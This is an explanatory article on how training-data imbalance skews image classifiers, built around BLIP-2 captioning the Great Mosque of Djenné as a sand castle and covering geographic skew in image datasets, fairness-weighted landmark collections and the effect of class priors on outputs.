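# Training-data imbalance in image classifiers: why familiar places and objects dominate the outputs

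## What does it mean for frequently labelled places to dominate a model's output?

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. It learns from large collections of pictures with labels or captions. Some places, objects and kinds of building appear in these collections thousands of times and others hardly at all, which is called training-data imbalance. A model trained on uneven data tends to do better on common things, and it may also give their names to pictures of rarer ones. It is often hard to establish how much of a particular error comes from the imbalance.

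### A mosque and a sand castle

A small case from heritage studies shows the difficulty. For *(Re)framing Built Heritage through the Machinic Gaze*, Arora, Magee and Munn (2023) ran one photograph of each of five UNESCO World Heritage sites through BLIP-2, a model that writes short captions. It captioned the Great Mosque of Djenné, in Mali, "a large sand castle with people walking in front of it". Google's Vision service, which returns a list of labels with a relevance probability for each, gave "Castle" along with "Sand", "Desert" and "Archaeological site". "Mosque" is missing from the published list, but Vision may still have returned it, because the researchers pruned the top thirty labels by hand (journal version, Arora, Magee and Munn, 2024).

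The building is fairly well known. Smarthistory, an art-history website, describes it as the largest mud-built structure in the world. Local masons completed the present mosque in 1907. It has three minarets, a row of cone-topped columns partly embedded in the wall, and timber beams across the exterior.

Arora and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the language of castles corresponds to similar visual patterns in the training data. The other, which concerns imbalance directly, is that telling a place of worship from a playful imitation of a castle depends on the "relative mass of images and labels in the training set". On this view, BLIP-2 returned "sand castle" because Djenné has had less attention from tourists and archaeologists than other sites, and so has fewer labelled pictures.

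That may be right, but the study could not have shown it, though its stated purpose was to interpret images, not to assess captioning systems. It rests on five photographs. The 2023 preprint describes the chosen buildings as "likely underrepresented" in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, but the researchers did not count how many images of them it contains. They also did not run a heavily photographed mosque through the same model for comparison. They picked the Old City of Sana'a under the same assumption of scarcity, yet BLIP-2 returned "an aerial view of the old city of yemen". Either Sana'a has more pictures in the data than they supposed, or scarcity alone does not produce the error.

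They also gave UNESCO's written description of Djenné to three image generators. Two versions of Stable Diffusion drew no mosque, but all four of Midjourney's pictures contained a recognisable version of Djenné's mosque. This suggests that pictures of the mosque were available for a model to learn from, which would count against the scarcity account. However, Midjourney and BLIP-2 learned from different data, so the result does not settle what BLIP-2 had to learn from.

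"The training set" is an imprecise phrase here, because a model's parts can be trained on different data. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with three parts: an image encoder trained in an earlier project, a language model trained only on text, and a small module that connects them. Only the connecting module was trained on the paper's own 129 million images, 115 million of which came from LAION. A count of Djenné photographs in LAION would therefore leave out what the image encoder had already learned, and what the language model had learned about castles.

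### How a model arrives at a name

The plainest kind of model is the supervised classifier. Its makers collect images, each with a label from a fixed list, the label set. For an image, the network computes a score $z_k$ for every class $k$ on the list, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps to minimize the total of $-\log p$ over all the training images, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. A confident wrong answer adds a lot to this total, while a confident right one adds almost nothing. If the scores for a photograph are 2 for "castle", 1 for "mosque" and 0 for "barn", the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the output is "castle".

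Those percentages compare the listed classes with one another. They add up to 100 whatever the picture shows, so even a photograph of a giraffe would be labelled a castle, a mosque or a barn. The class prior, the share of training examples that belong to a class, also affects the scores, because training reduces a loss summed over all the examples, and a class with more examples contributes more terms to that sum.

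An image-text model has no fixed list of labels, so the user can supply a different list each time. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and training moves each image's vector closer to its own caption's vector and further from those of other captions. To classify an image, the user types the candidate labels ("a photo of a mosque", "a photo of a castle"), and the model returns the one whose vector best matches the image's.

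A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image, usually with a question or instruction, and outputs free text. BLIP-2 is an early example. At each step the model computes a probability for every word (strictly, every word fragment) in its vocabulary, given the image and the words so far. After "a large sand", for example, "castle" is a likely next word and "mosque" a very unlikely one. The output therefore depends on how often phrases appear in text as well as how often things appear in pictures.

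In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested all three kinds of model on the same 31,250 photographs from ImageNet, the standard test collection, which has 1,000 classes. On the original labels, the supervised classifier EVA-02 was right 90.1% of the time, the image-text model SigLIP 2 84.1%, and GPT-4o, a VLM from 2024, 76.4%. After annotators relabelled the photographs more carefully, the figures were 90.0%, 87.1% and 82.4%, so faulty labels had caused nearly half of the gap between EVA-02 and GPT-4o. For one photograph of a suspension bridge and a mountain, EVA-02 answered "pier", GPT-4o answered "steel arch bridge", and SigLIP 2 was right.

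The format of the test also limits which errors can appear. *Tanawpamana* (2026), a benchmark of Philippine heritage sites, usefully tests whether a VLM can recognise a site separately from whether it can supply facts about it. But every question has four options, so a model can answer "sand castle" only if the test's designers included it. Kisel and colleagues found that replacing random wrong options with easily confused ones lowered accuracy by 10–15%.

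### What "mass" can mean

The obvious reading of "mass" is the number of examples in a class. In most large collections, these numbers form a long tail, in which a few classes (the head) have most of the examples and very many classes (the tail) have a handful each. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) reports a strong correlation between how often a class occurred in the training of a vision-language model (VLM) and the model's accuracy on that class. It also reports that the models already contained the information needed to tell classes apart, but needed enough training examples to turn it into a correct answer. A model can therefore fail on a rare class even though its image encoder registers the relevant differences.

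A class can have many examples that still leave out most of what belongs to it. A collection might hold a hundred thousand pictures labelled "mosque", nearly all showing domes and tiled or stone walls. "Mosque" would then be among the classes with the most examples, but its coverage, meaning how much of the class's real variety the examples show, would be poor. An earthen mosque with conical pinnacles would look unlike the pictures with that label. This mismatch is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model learned from and the images people use it on. Adding more pictures of domed mosques would not reduce the shift.

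A classifier may also mislabel an image because its label set has no name for what the image shows. A supervised classifier whose labels include "castle", "church" and "palace" but not "mosque" will mislabel the mosque at Djenné, however many photographs of it the classifier has processed. This happens in ordinary test data too. Kisel and colleagues found that none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes correctly named anything in 4.3% of the photographs they re-examined. They counted every answer on those images as correct because they had no better rule.

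BLIP-2 has no label set, so a missing name cannot explain why it captioned the mosque as a sand castle. The remaining possible explanations are count and coverage. When Arora and colleagues mention the "proportionate mass of labelled images of Djenné, relative to other sites", they are referring to the count for a single building, which affects whether the model produces the word "Djenné". But the caption misidentified the kind of thing in the picture, so the relevant images are those labelled "mosque" and "sand castle". A model trained without a single photograph of Djenné could still return "mosque" if it had learned from enough similar mosques.

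### Rival explanations, and how to tell them apart

A modest experiment could distinguish between two explanations, the scarcity of Djenné photographs and the narrow coverage of mosques. It would use the small earthen mosques of northern Côte d'Ivoire, which are in a related style, and equally little-known mosques with domes. Someone could count how often each building occurs in the training captions, then have the model caption photographs of them all. If the model labels the domed mosques as mosques and the earthen ones as castles, the number of photographs of each particular building does not explain the difference.

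Resemblance is another possible explanation. The walls are the colour of sand, the towers and pinnacles are shaped roughly like a toy castle's, and the photographer framed the mosque so tightly that the surrounding market is out of view. The caption mentions people walking in front, so the error occurred despite a cue to scale, although sand-sculpture festivals do put up castles taller than their visitors. One could test for resemblance by keeping the building but changing the photograph, either by shifting the walls from tan to grey or by using a wider shot that includes the market. If "sand castle" disappears, colour or framing was responsible. Poor coverage could still have contributed, because it would explain why "mosque" lost, while resemblance explains why the wrong answer was "sand castle" and not "barn".

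The remaining possible cause is the captioner's tendency to use common nouns, which BLIP-2's training encouraged. For each web image, Li and colleagues generated ten synthetic captions, ranked them and the original web caption by how well they matched the image, and kept the best two. The method comes from an earlier paper, *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), which prints some examples. A castle whose web caption gave its building date, 1180, received the synthetic caption "a large building with a lot of windows on it". A picture whose web caption placed it in Reichenfels, Austria, received "a potted plant sitting on top of a pile of rocks". If captions like these often ranked in the top two, the model learned from text with fewer names than the original web captions. Another of the five sites, the Tombs of Buganda Kings at Kasubi in Uganda, received a caption that fits this pattern and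 is true but of little use: "the roof is made of straw".

Other experiments show that a name missing from the output can still be within reach. Chung and Yu (2023), in *VLIS*, changed how a VLM's words get selected without training it further. Their score for each candidate word is

$$p_{\text{text}}(\text{word}) \times \frac{p_{\text{VLM}}(\text{word} \mid \text{image})}{p_{\text{VLM}}(\text{word})}$$

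where $p_{\text{text}}$ comes from a separate language model that never receives the image. The fraction measures how much this particular image raises the chance of the word, so a word that the VLM favours for every image gets no benefit from being a favourite. (They estimate the denominator by giving the VLM a plain black image and a plain white one.) With the usual method the VLM failed to name the footballer Diego Maradona in one picture and the film character Don Corleone in another, and with the new score both names appeared. Two pictures are only an illustration. Some of the credit may also belong to the second language model, which can complete a name once it has begun, but the evidence linking the name to the picture had to come from the VLM.

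In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) found much the same in a newer VLM, Qwen2.5VL-7B. When asked once to identify cars and aircraft, the model gave correct but generic names for almost 75% of the pictures. The best of 64 attempts was far more specific, but some of that improvement must be lucky guessing, because the judge that picked the best attempt knew the right answer. The researchers suspect that the model favours generic names because generic words are much more common than specific ones in its training data. If so, this tendency also results from imbalance, though in the words rather than the photographs.

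Repeated questions could also separate habit from missing information at Djenné, because BLIP-2 can answer questions as well as write captions. *Beyond Sight* (2024) uses a suitable procedure, which puts the question "Where was this image taken?" to a model five times and grades the answers together, from "Strongly Known" (several correct identifications) down to "Unknown" (general features or irrelevant landmarks). A single answer of "Djenné" among the five would point to habit, but five answers describing a beach would not. Even a strong habit of using common nouns would explain only the missing name, since it predicts a caption such as "a large building" or "a mosque". "Sand castle" is fairly specific and wrong, so some mixture of resemblance and poor coverage looks likelier to explain that choice of words. BLIP-2 also dates from January 2023, so its caption is weak evidence about what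 a current model would return.

### Accuracy gaps and over-prediction

"Dominate" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a model is right more often about the common classes (an accuracy gap) or that it outputs a class more often than that class is the right answer (over-prediction). The invented counts below are for two classifiers that each receive 100 images of castles, 100 of mosques and 100 of barns.

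| Classifier | Images | Output "castle" | Output "mosque" | Output "barn" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 castles | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 100 mosques | 35 | 60 | 5 |
| A | 100 barns | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| A | All 300 | 140 | 70 | 90 |
| B | 100 castles | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 100 mosques | 5 | 60 | 35 |
| B | 100 barns | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| B | All 300 | 100 | 80 | 120 |

Both classifiers are right about 90% of castles and 60% of mosques, so both have a 30-point accuracy gap, and accuracy alone does not distinguish them. However, classifier A outputs "castle" 140 times for 100 castles. If someone used A to search an archive for castles, only 64% of the results would be castles, compared with 90% for B. Classifier B over-predicts "barn", which is not its most accurate class.

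The Djenné caption is a single entry in the mosque row of a table like this. Showing that castles dominate BLIP-2's output would require the rest of that row and the castle column.

Over-prediction also depends on which pictures people submit. If classifier A received 900 castles instead of 100, with its error rates and the other two rows unchanged, it would output "castle" 860 times, slightly less often than castles appear. It would still label 35 of every 100 mosques as castles.

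## Which places and buildings fill image datasets, and why?

Arora and colleagues assumed that Djenné was scarce in LAION but did not count its images. Other researchers have counted images, mostly by country rather than by building, and nearly all found the United States at or near the top, with Africa and South America far behind. These counts are less precise than they look, because few images in these collections include a record of where they were taken. Most groups therefore had to infer the country from other information, and the results vary considerably with the method.

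### Collections with fixed labels

*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) examined two collections used to train many supervised classifiers, using web addresses and surrounding text to identify the country each image came from. This worked for roughly 2 million of the 9 million or so images in Open Images. More than 32% of those came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. China supplied 1% and India 2%, although the two have more than a third of the world's people. A smaller portion of the 14 million images in ImageNet's full 2011 release could be located, of which about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. The paper acknowledges that the located images may differ from the rest, but the rest would have to be very different for India's share of images to match its share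 of world population.

To test how geographic imbalance in training data affects classifiers, researchers asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web images for given labels from a community they belonged to. They ran the images through two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Open Images. Both networks gave "bridegroom" a far lower probability on the Hyderabad pictures than on the standard test pictures. The ImageNet network often labelled them "chain mail", and sometimes "cloth", "academic gown" or "vestment". In another test, which used web images from 15 countries, pictures of American bridegrooms mostly received high probabilities, while those from Ethiopia and Pakistan ranged from high to low. For some other labels, the country made little difference.

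An embroidered wedding coat looks a bit like armour, so the error may have arisen because the training data had too few bridegrooms dressed like these. However, when the researchers mapped which parts of a picture had most influenced the answer, the map highlighted the face and not the clothes in every case they examined. Either the faces did push the network towards "chain mail", or the mapping technique was misleading. The researchers did not count South Asian weddings in the training data or retrain with more of them, so scarcity is a plausible cause but untested here. The tests may also understate the gap, because the pictures came from web searches and, for the 15 countries, from an image classifier's own labels, and those tools would tend to miss the bridegrooms that are hardest for classifiers to recognise.

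Photographs are unevenly spread among individual buildings, which country totals do not show. *Google Landmarks Dataset v2* (Weyand, Araujo and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection in which each class is a single place. Its training set has 4.1 million photographs of 203,000 landmarks, or about 20 each on average, but 57% of the landmarks have ten photographs or fewer and 38% have five or fewer. These counts are exact because every photograph comes from a named category on Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia. The landmarks lie in 246 of the 249 countries and territories on the standard international list, but Weyand and colleagues call the set "by no means a representative sample of the world". A later paper by several of the same researchers identifies Africa, India and China as having far too few landmarks in the dataset for their populations. Churches are by far the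 largest category, followed by parks and museums.

For *WikiChurches* (2021), Barz and Denzler collected 9,485 images of 9,346 European churches so that classifiers could learn architectural styles. They limited the dataset to Europe partly because the experts they consulted knew that continent best. According to Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, 38% of the churches are in Germany and 11% are in France. Together with the United Kingdom and Spain, these countries account for two thirds of the churches. Gothic and Romanesque churches make up two thirds of the images, while 31 of the 64 main styles have only one image each.

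Barz and Denzler attribute the dominance of those two styles to photographers' taste, which doesn't fit well with their own data. Nearly 99% of the churches have exactly one image, so a church popular with photographers counts no more than a village church photographed once. To be included, a church needed at least one photograph and a style label in Wikidata, and the label may well have been the scarcer of the two. The researchers also filed Gothic Revival churches under Gothic because the two are hard to tell apart by eye, which enlarged an already big class.

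Barz and Denzler then trained a classifier on the six largest styles. It did best on Modern churches, although some other styles had up to seven times as many training images. It did worst on Renaissance churches, the smallest class, and labelled as many as 36% of them Baroque. Resemblance between styles affected these results, because Modern churches look unlike all the others, whereas Renaissance and Baroque churches share many features. Class size also mattered. When they trained on equal numbers of images from each style, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on the largest class and rose on every other class.

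### Captioned web images

Image-text models and VLMs learn from much larger collections of web images, and the best measurements of these are recent. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, profiled three of them: the English part of Re-LAION (a cleaned-up LAION), DataComp1B and CC12M. For each of 20 common things, such as houses, hotels, roads, beaches and flags, they took up to a million captions per dataset that mentioned it. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out the place names and chose a country using a gazetteer. On 5,000 real captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries this method gave were right (its precision), and it found 93% of the countries present (its recall). A separate classifier then discarded pictures in which the thing did not appear.

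The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images that Basu and colleagues could locate, while Africa accounted for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. In Re-LAION, 15 countries accounted for 77.2% of the images, and 12 of the top 15 were the same in all three datasets. These shares exclude the 55% to 58% of captions that included no location. In Re-LAION, 83% of kitchen captions included no location, compared with 37% for houses and 17% for hotels.

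In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) got a less lopsided result with a different method, matching captions on any subject against a fixed list of country names, nationalities, capitals and selected cities. The United States' share was 13.6% in DataComp1B, 14.6% in a set of English Wikipedia images, 16.3% in the web collection COYO-700M and 21.2% in RedCaps, which comes from Reddit. In CC12M, Iceland came first with 10.2%, ahead of the United States with 10.0%.

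The list probably explains part of the difference, because Americans often caption photographs with a town or state, and a list with 294 city entries for the whole world will miss most of those. When Basu and colleagues tried plain matching against place names on their hand-labelled captions, it found only 28% of the countries. Small samples may explain some of the rest. In RedCaps, Nayeem and Rafiei found just two captions each for Canada, China, Germany and India, so the American share of 21% must also come from few captions. Iceland came first, which they suggest may be due to repeated websites or clusters of similar content. Basu and colleagues found the United States and Britain ahead in the same dataset.

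*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports another count, a search of an earlier LAION release for country names alone. China had the most mentions, but only 23% of those images showed a person. Many of the others may be product photographs, and some may show porcelain, which is also called "china". None of these counts establishes where the photos were taken, since a "Japanese car" may be parked in Ohio. The general pattern of a few rich countries and a long tail is solid, but a figure such as "the United States supplies 14%" means little without its method.

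It is unclear whether the balance is improving. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), an audit of nearly 4,000 datasets, found no significant change in geographical representation over a decade, even though the number of countries and languages represented kept growing. The audit did not cover photographs, but the makers of image datasets draw on much the same web.

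### How the imbalance builds up

A photograph of a building has to get through several steps before a model can learn from it, and nearly all of them favor rich or heavily visited places.

Before a place can appear in these datasets, someone has to own a camera and upload a picture of it. For *Flickr Africa* (2023), Naggita, LaChance and Xiang searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied much of ImageNet and Open Images, for the name of every African country and of four European countries with populations close to those of African ones. Switzerland had 129,517 images with usable location data and Sierra Leone had 7,303, although each has between eight and nine million people. Finland had about 40 times as many as the Central African Republic. The searches used the countries' English names, but this can hardly explain the Swiss lead, since English is the official language of Sierra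 Leone and not of Switzerland.

The size of a country's economy seems to matter a great deal to how many images of it a dataset contains. Basu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.82 between a country's GDP and its number of images, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and Nayeem and Rafiei report 0.78. Total GDP is the best predictor. In Re-LAION, population and income per person each had only a weak correlation with the number of images. For houses, the correlation with GDP was just 0.28, so the pattern may be less reliable for ordinary buildings than for most of the other things on the list.

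Many of the people who upload photographs are visitors. Naggita and colleagues compared where a sample of photographs was taken with where each photographer claimed to live. Foreigners had taken most of the African pictures, while locals had taken most of the European ones. The pictures from Madagascar came largely from poor areas along main roads near national parks, where one would expect tourists but wouldn't go to record the country's buildings.

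More images do not guarantee better coverage. Basu and colleagues measured how varied each country's images were, using a score that estimates the number of effectively different images in a set. Variety correlated only moderately with the number of images, with an average rank correlation of 0.54 in Re-LAION. Norway had more images than Mexico but less variety, because so many of them showed mountains, scenic views and bridges.

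Most image collections with fixed labels began with a list of English nouns, as DeVries, Misra and colleagues point out in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), and an English search misses photographs tagged only in Hindi. When they searched Flickr for the same nouns in both languages, they got visibly different pictures. Searching for a place by name also narrows the results. Mandal, Leavy and Little report in *Dataset Diversity* (2021) that a search for "Egypt" returns pyramids and one for "Paris" returns the Eiffel Tower. They also mention that ImageNet's makers translated their search terms into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. If Shankar and colleagues are roughly right that 1% of ImageNet's pictures come from China, the Chinese searches cannot have added many pictures from there.

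Captions in other languages shift the balance. South America's share rises from 1.8% in the English captions that Basu and colleagues examined to 26.4% in the Spanish ones. Nayeem and Rafiei found that the American share of mentions fell from 20.0% in English Wikipedia captions to 8.5% in a mixture of French, German, Spanish and Japanese ones. But the ten largest economies still had 53.5% of the mentions in the mixture. Collecting in more languages helps the countries where those languages are spoken, and the languages with the most material online tend to be those of large economies.

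Landmark collections depend on volunteers as well. Weyand and colleagues queried Google's database of facts for terms such as "tourist attractions". They followed each result to its Wikipedia article, then to the matching category on Wikimedia Commons, and downloaded the photographs there. A mosque without a Wikipedia article could not be included, however many pictures of it existed elsewhere. Weyand and colleagues write that a country's total depends heavily on how active its Commons volunteers are, and Barz and Denzler suspect that Germany's lead in churches also reflects volunteer activity. Neither group measured this, though comparing each country's number of active editors with its number of churches in the dataset would be a fairly simple check.

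Filtering also favors images with English captions. The LAION and DataComp teams collected far more image-caption pairs than they kept. They used OpenAI's CLIP to compare each image with its caption and threw out the pairs that matched poorly. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's raw pool, keeping the best-matching 30%. English made up 35.5% of the captions in a random sample, and 48% of the English captions passed. On those figures, the filter raises the English share to about 57%. Stock-photo sites had some of the highest pass rates, and most of the country domains with the lowest pass rates were outside the West.

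CLIP learned from English captions, so its preference for English is expected. Among English captions alone, the gap between Western and other countries was smaller, though it did not always disappear. Hong and colleagues also warn that some websites have better captions than others, in which case some of the filter's removals were justified. Even so, a photograph of Djenné with a French caption would, on average, have been less likely to pass the filter than one with an English caption.

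Cleaning a dataset can also remove many of its rarely photographed places. The cleaned version of Weyand and colleagues' training set has 1.2 million images of 15,000 landmarks, which is about 29% of the original photographs but only 7% of the places. Licences exclude pictures too. About 80% of the African pictures that Naggita and colleagues found on Flickr were marked "All Rights Reserved", so they can't be used in a collection like Open Images, which accepts only open licences. The researchers give no comparable figure for Europe, so this may not put Africa at any special disadvantage.

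### What would a fair collection contain?

One way to judge a dataset's balance is to compare it with the real world. Basu and colleagues did this for Re-LAION, using outside statistics for eight of the 20 things they studied. They counted a country as under-represented if its share of the images was less than two thirds of its real share, and over-represented if it was more than one and a half times that share. For houses, 47.5% of countries were under-represented and 14.5% were over-represented. The United States was consistently over-represented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often under-represented.

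This works for houses, because governments count them. Nobody has an agreed count of landmarks. Kim, Araujo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Fairer Landmark Recognition Dataset*, therefore started from what matters to people. They define a landmark's relevance in two ways: how important or useful the place is in someone's own life, as a market or a school might be, and whether people would want to visit or remember it if everyone in the world could go anywhere. To estimate this they used contributions to Google Maps (photographs, ratings and reviews), together with the gender, age and country of the contributors. The relevance of a landmark $c$ is

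$$P(c) = \sum_h P(c \mid h)\,P(h)$$

where $h$ is a demographic group, such as women living in Canada. $P(c \mid h)$ is the share of that group's contributions that went to the landmark, and $P(h)$ is the group's share of the world's population. A plain count of contributions amounts to the same sum with the group's share of all contributions in place of $P(h)$.

Suppose a region of one million people uploads 1,000 photographs, 50 of them of a cathedral, and a region of two million uploads 100, 10 of them of a mosque. A plain count gives 50 photographs of the cathedral and 10 of the mosque. The formula instead multiplies each building's share of its region's photographs by that region's share of the total population. The cathedral then gets 5% of one third, or 1.7%, and the mosque gets 10% of two thirds, or 6.7%.

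A follow-up, *Improving Fairness in Large-Scale Object Recognition by CrowdSourced Demographic Information* (Kim, Araujo and colleagues, 2022), adds cultural and historical importance to the definitions, though the scores it computes concern tourism, with photograph uploads as the measure. Its lists show how much the uploaders matter:

| Rank | All uploaders, unweighted | African uploaders | European uploaders | All uploaders, weighted by population |
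|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eiffel Tower | Table Mountain | Eiffel Tower | Eiffel Tower |
| 2 | Colosseum | V&A Waterfront, Cape Town | Colosseum | Taj Mahal |
| 3 | Taj Mahal | Eiffel Tower | St Peter's Basilica | Louvre |
| 4 | Louvre | Giza pyramids | Louvre | Great Mosque of Mecca |
| 5 | St Peter's Basilica | Great Mosque of Mecca | Charles Bridge, Prague | Prophet's Mosque, Medina |

The change is larger further down the list. Only 65% of the 10,000 most relevant landmarks after weighting were in the top 10,000 before it, so a classifier built from the raw counts would leave out 3,500 of them. The follow-up also includes an optional boost for small countries that replaces a country's population with, for example, its square root. A country with 100 times as many people as another then gets 10 times the weight.

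The method has to treat people who upload as representative of those who do not. A Nigerian with a smartphone represents a great many Nigerians without one, who might care about different places. South Africans and Egyptians also upload so much more than other Africans that the favourite landmark of Nigerians comes only 26th on the African list, although Nigeria has the largest population on the continent. The definition also assumes that anyone can travel anywhere, while the data record where people could afford to go. Kim and colleagues admit this, and add that it has the benefit of giving more weight to locals who know a place well.

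They argue that fairness does not come from balancing the number of landmarks per continent, so it is a little awkward that they present, as a sign of improvement, a chart in which each continent's share of landmarks has moved closer to its share of population.

In the same paper, Kim and colleagues argue for favouring famous sites. Most people would expect a landmark recogniser to know the Eiffel Tower, they write, and only a few would care about a lesser-known landmark in someone's neighbourhood. This is a fair point, because when photographs and labelling time are limited, it makes sense to use them where they will help the most people. But the weighting hardly affects the most famous sites. The Eiffel Tower stays first, and it comes third even among African uploaders. Sites compete mainly for places in the middle of the list, where what users want is a weaker argument. A company learns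 this from its existing users, and if they resemble the people who upload photographs, the same groups will be missing.

A dataset built to serve existing demand would include few or no images of a little-visited site, such as one of the small earthen mosques of northern Côte d'Ivoire, because hardly anyone would notice if a classifier failed to recognize it. Under population-weighted relevance, the mosque gains only if people from a group with few uploaders contribute pictures of it. If nobody does, it has no score. Kim and colleagues gave such landmarks the lowest available score when they drew images for their 2021 test sets, so the mosque could be included, but only by chance. The example draw in the 2022 follow-up shows how much chance affects the results. The pyramids at Giza got 28 images, an aquarium in Veracruz got 3, and the Srikalahasti Temple in India got none, although the temple's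 score was slightly higher than the aquarium's.

Some collections are instead designed to have a similar number of images in every class. The mosque would then have about as many images as the Eiffel Tower, if it was on the list of classes and enough photographs of it existed.

All of these rules concern the mosque's own name. The label "mosque" needs varied images, and a dataset that matches the real world might not be varied enough. If earthen mosques are a small fraction of the world's mosques, a proportional dataset would contain very few of them, so its makers would have to overrepresent them deliberately.

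## How does the number of examples enter a classifier's decision?

A classifier trained on many castles and few mosques will tend to answer "castle" when a picture could be either. For an ideal classifier, the size of this tendency can be calculated with elementary probability. Real networks have further trouble with small classes, partly because of how training sets their parameters and partly because they have few pictures to learn from. Even a large class can cover its subject poorly, and equalizing the class counts does not fix this.

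### The class prior

Suppose a supervised classifier has only two labels, and its training data hold 9,000 castles and 1,000 mosques. Someone gives it a photograph with certain visual features, $x$, such as tan walls and a square tower. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the building is a mosque:

$$P(\text{mosque} \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{mosque})\,P(\text{mosque})}{P(x)}$$

Here $P(x \mid \text{mosque})$ is the share of mosques that have these features, and $P(\text{mosque})$ is the class prior, 0.1 in this case. Dividing by the same expression for castles removes $P(x)$ and leaves the odds:

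$$\frac{P(\text{mosque} \mid x)}{P(\text{castle} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{mosque})}{P(x \mid \text{castle})} \times \frac{P(\text{mosque})}{P(\text{castle})}$$

If a training set has nine castle images for every mosque image, and the features in a new image are three times as likely in a mosque as in a castle, the odds of mosque to castle are 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3. The classifier therefore gives "mosque" a probability of 25%. With equal numbers of castle and mosque images, the probability would be 75%.

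The training loss pushes the network towards the same answer as Bayes' rule, although nobody programs the rule into it. Suppose 2% of the castles and 6% of the mosques have these features, which makes 180 castles and 60 mosques. If the network cannot tell these 240 pictures apart, it has to give them all the same probability $p$ of being a mosque. They then add $-60\log p - 180\log(1-p)$ to the total loss, which is about 267 when $p$ is 75%, 166 when it is 50%, and 135 when it is 25%, the lowest possible value. The best $p$ is therefore the share of mosques among the training pictures that look like this one. *Disentangling Label Distribution for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2020) makes the general point that a network trained with this loss estimates the class probabilities that hold in its training data, and these depend on the training prior.

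The prior matters most when the evidence is weak:

| Evidence for "mosque" over "castle" | Output with 9,000 castles and 1,000 mosques | Output with 5,000 of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 9 to 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 20 to 1 | 69% | 95% |
| 100 to 1 | 92% | 99% |

With the unequal classes, the classifier chooses "mosque" only if the evidence favors it by more than 9 to 1. Compared with equal classes, this changes the answer only for pictures whose evidence favors "mosque" by between 1 to 1 and 9 to 1. For the rest, only the percentages change. The prior raises the network's score for "castle" relative to "mosque" by log 9, or about 2.2, on every picture. Someone who knows the class counts can subtract this amount afterwards, a correction called logit adjustment.

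If nine out of ten new pictures also show castles, "castle" is the best guess for an ambiguous picture, because 75% of the ambiguous ones really are castles. The classifier still gets all 60 mosques in the example wrong, while getting all 180 castles right. Favouring "castle" becomes an error when the mix of classes changes between training and use, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) calls prior shift. For instance, an archive of Malian architecture would contain few castles.

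Real networks follow this arithmetic only roughly. The 240 indistinguishable pictures are an idealisation, because a large network can usually tell its training photographs apart and bring the loss on each one close to zero. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the prior a network effectively learns can differ from the class counts, and estimates that prior from the network's outputs instead.

Even so, experiments show the predicted bias towards classes with more training images. In *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 113,000 ImageNet photographs, with between 4 and 570 in each of 1,000 classes, and tested it on equal numbers from every class. For classes with more than 100 training images, the network recognised 59% of the test pictures, but only 39% of the pictures it gave those labels were labelled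 correctly. For classes with fewer than 20 training images, it recognised 14% of the test pictures, and 57% of the pictures it gave those labels were labelled correctly. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a rough estimate of how often the network used the labels compared with how often it should have. It used those of the large classes about one and a half times as often as it should have, and those of the small classes about a quarter as often.

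### Too few pictures, or the wrong weights?

Bayes' rule uses the probability of the features in each class, which a classifier can't estimate well from a handful of pictures. If one mosque in fifty is earthen, a random sample of 1,000 mosques will include about 20 earthen ones, but a random sample of five has a 90% chance of including none. A network trained on so few pictures learns little about how mosques vary, and correcting for the prior doesn't add the missing information.

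Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, found a way to estimate how much of the damage comes from the network's last step. Most of a network converts the picture into a list of numbers, the feature vector $h$. The last layer holds a weight vector $w_k$ for each class and computes the score

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k = \lVert w_k \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_k + b_k$$

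where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors and $b_k$ is a constant for the class. The head start from the prior could sit entirely in $b_k$. However, Kang and colleagues found that these constants had a negligible effect on the answers, and that the length of the weight vector, $\lVert w_k \rVert$, tended to be greater for classes with more training images. *Investigate the Essence of Long-Tailed Recognition from a Unified Perspective* (2021) describes the same pattern in a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

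A class with a longer vector can score higher even when the picture's feature vector is closer in direction to another class's vector. Suppose the castle vector has length 2, and the mosque vector and the picture's feature vector each have length 1. If the feature vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the castle vector and 0.8 with the mosque vector, the scores are 1.0 for "castle" and 0.8 for "mosque".

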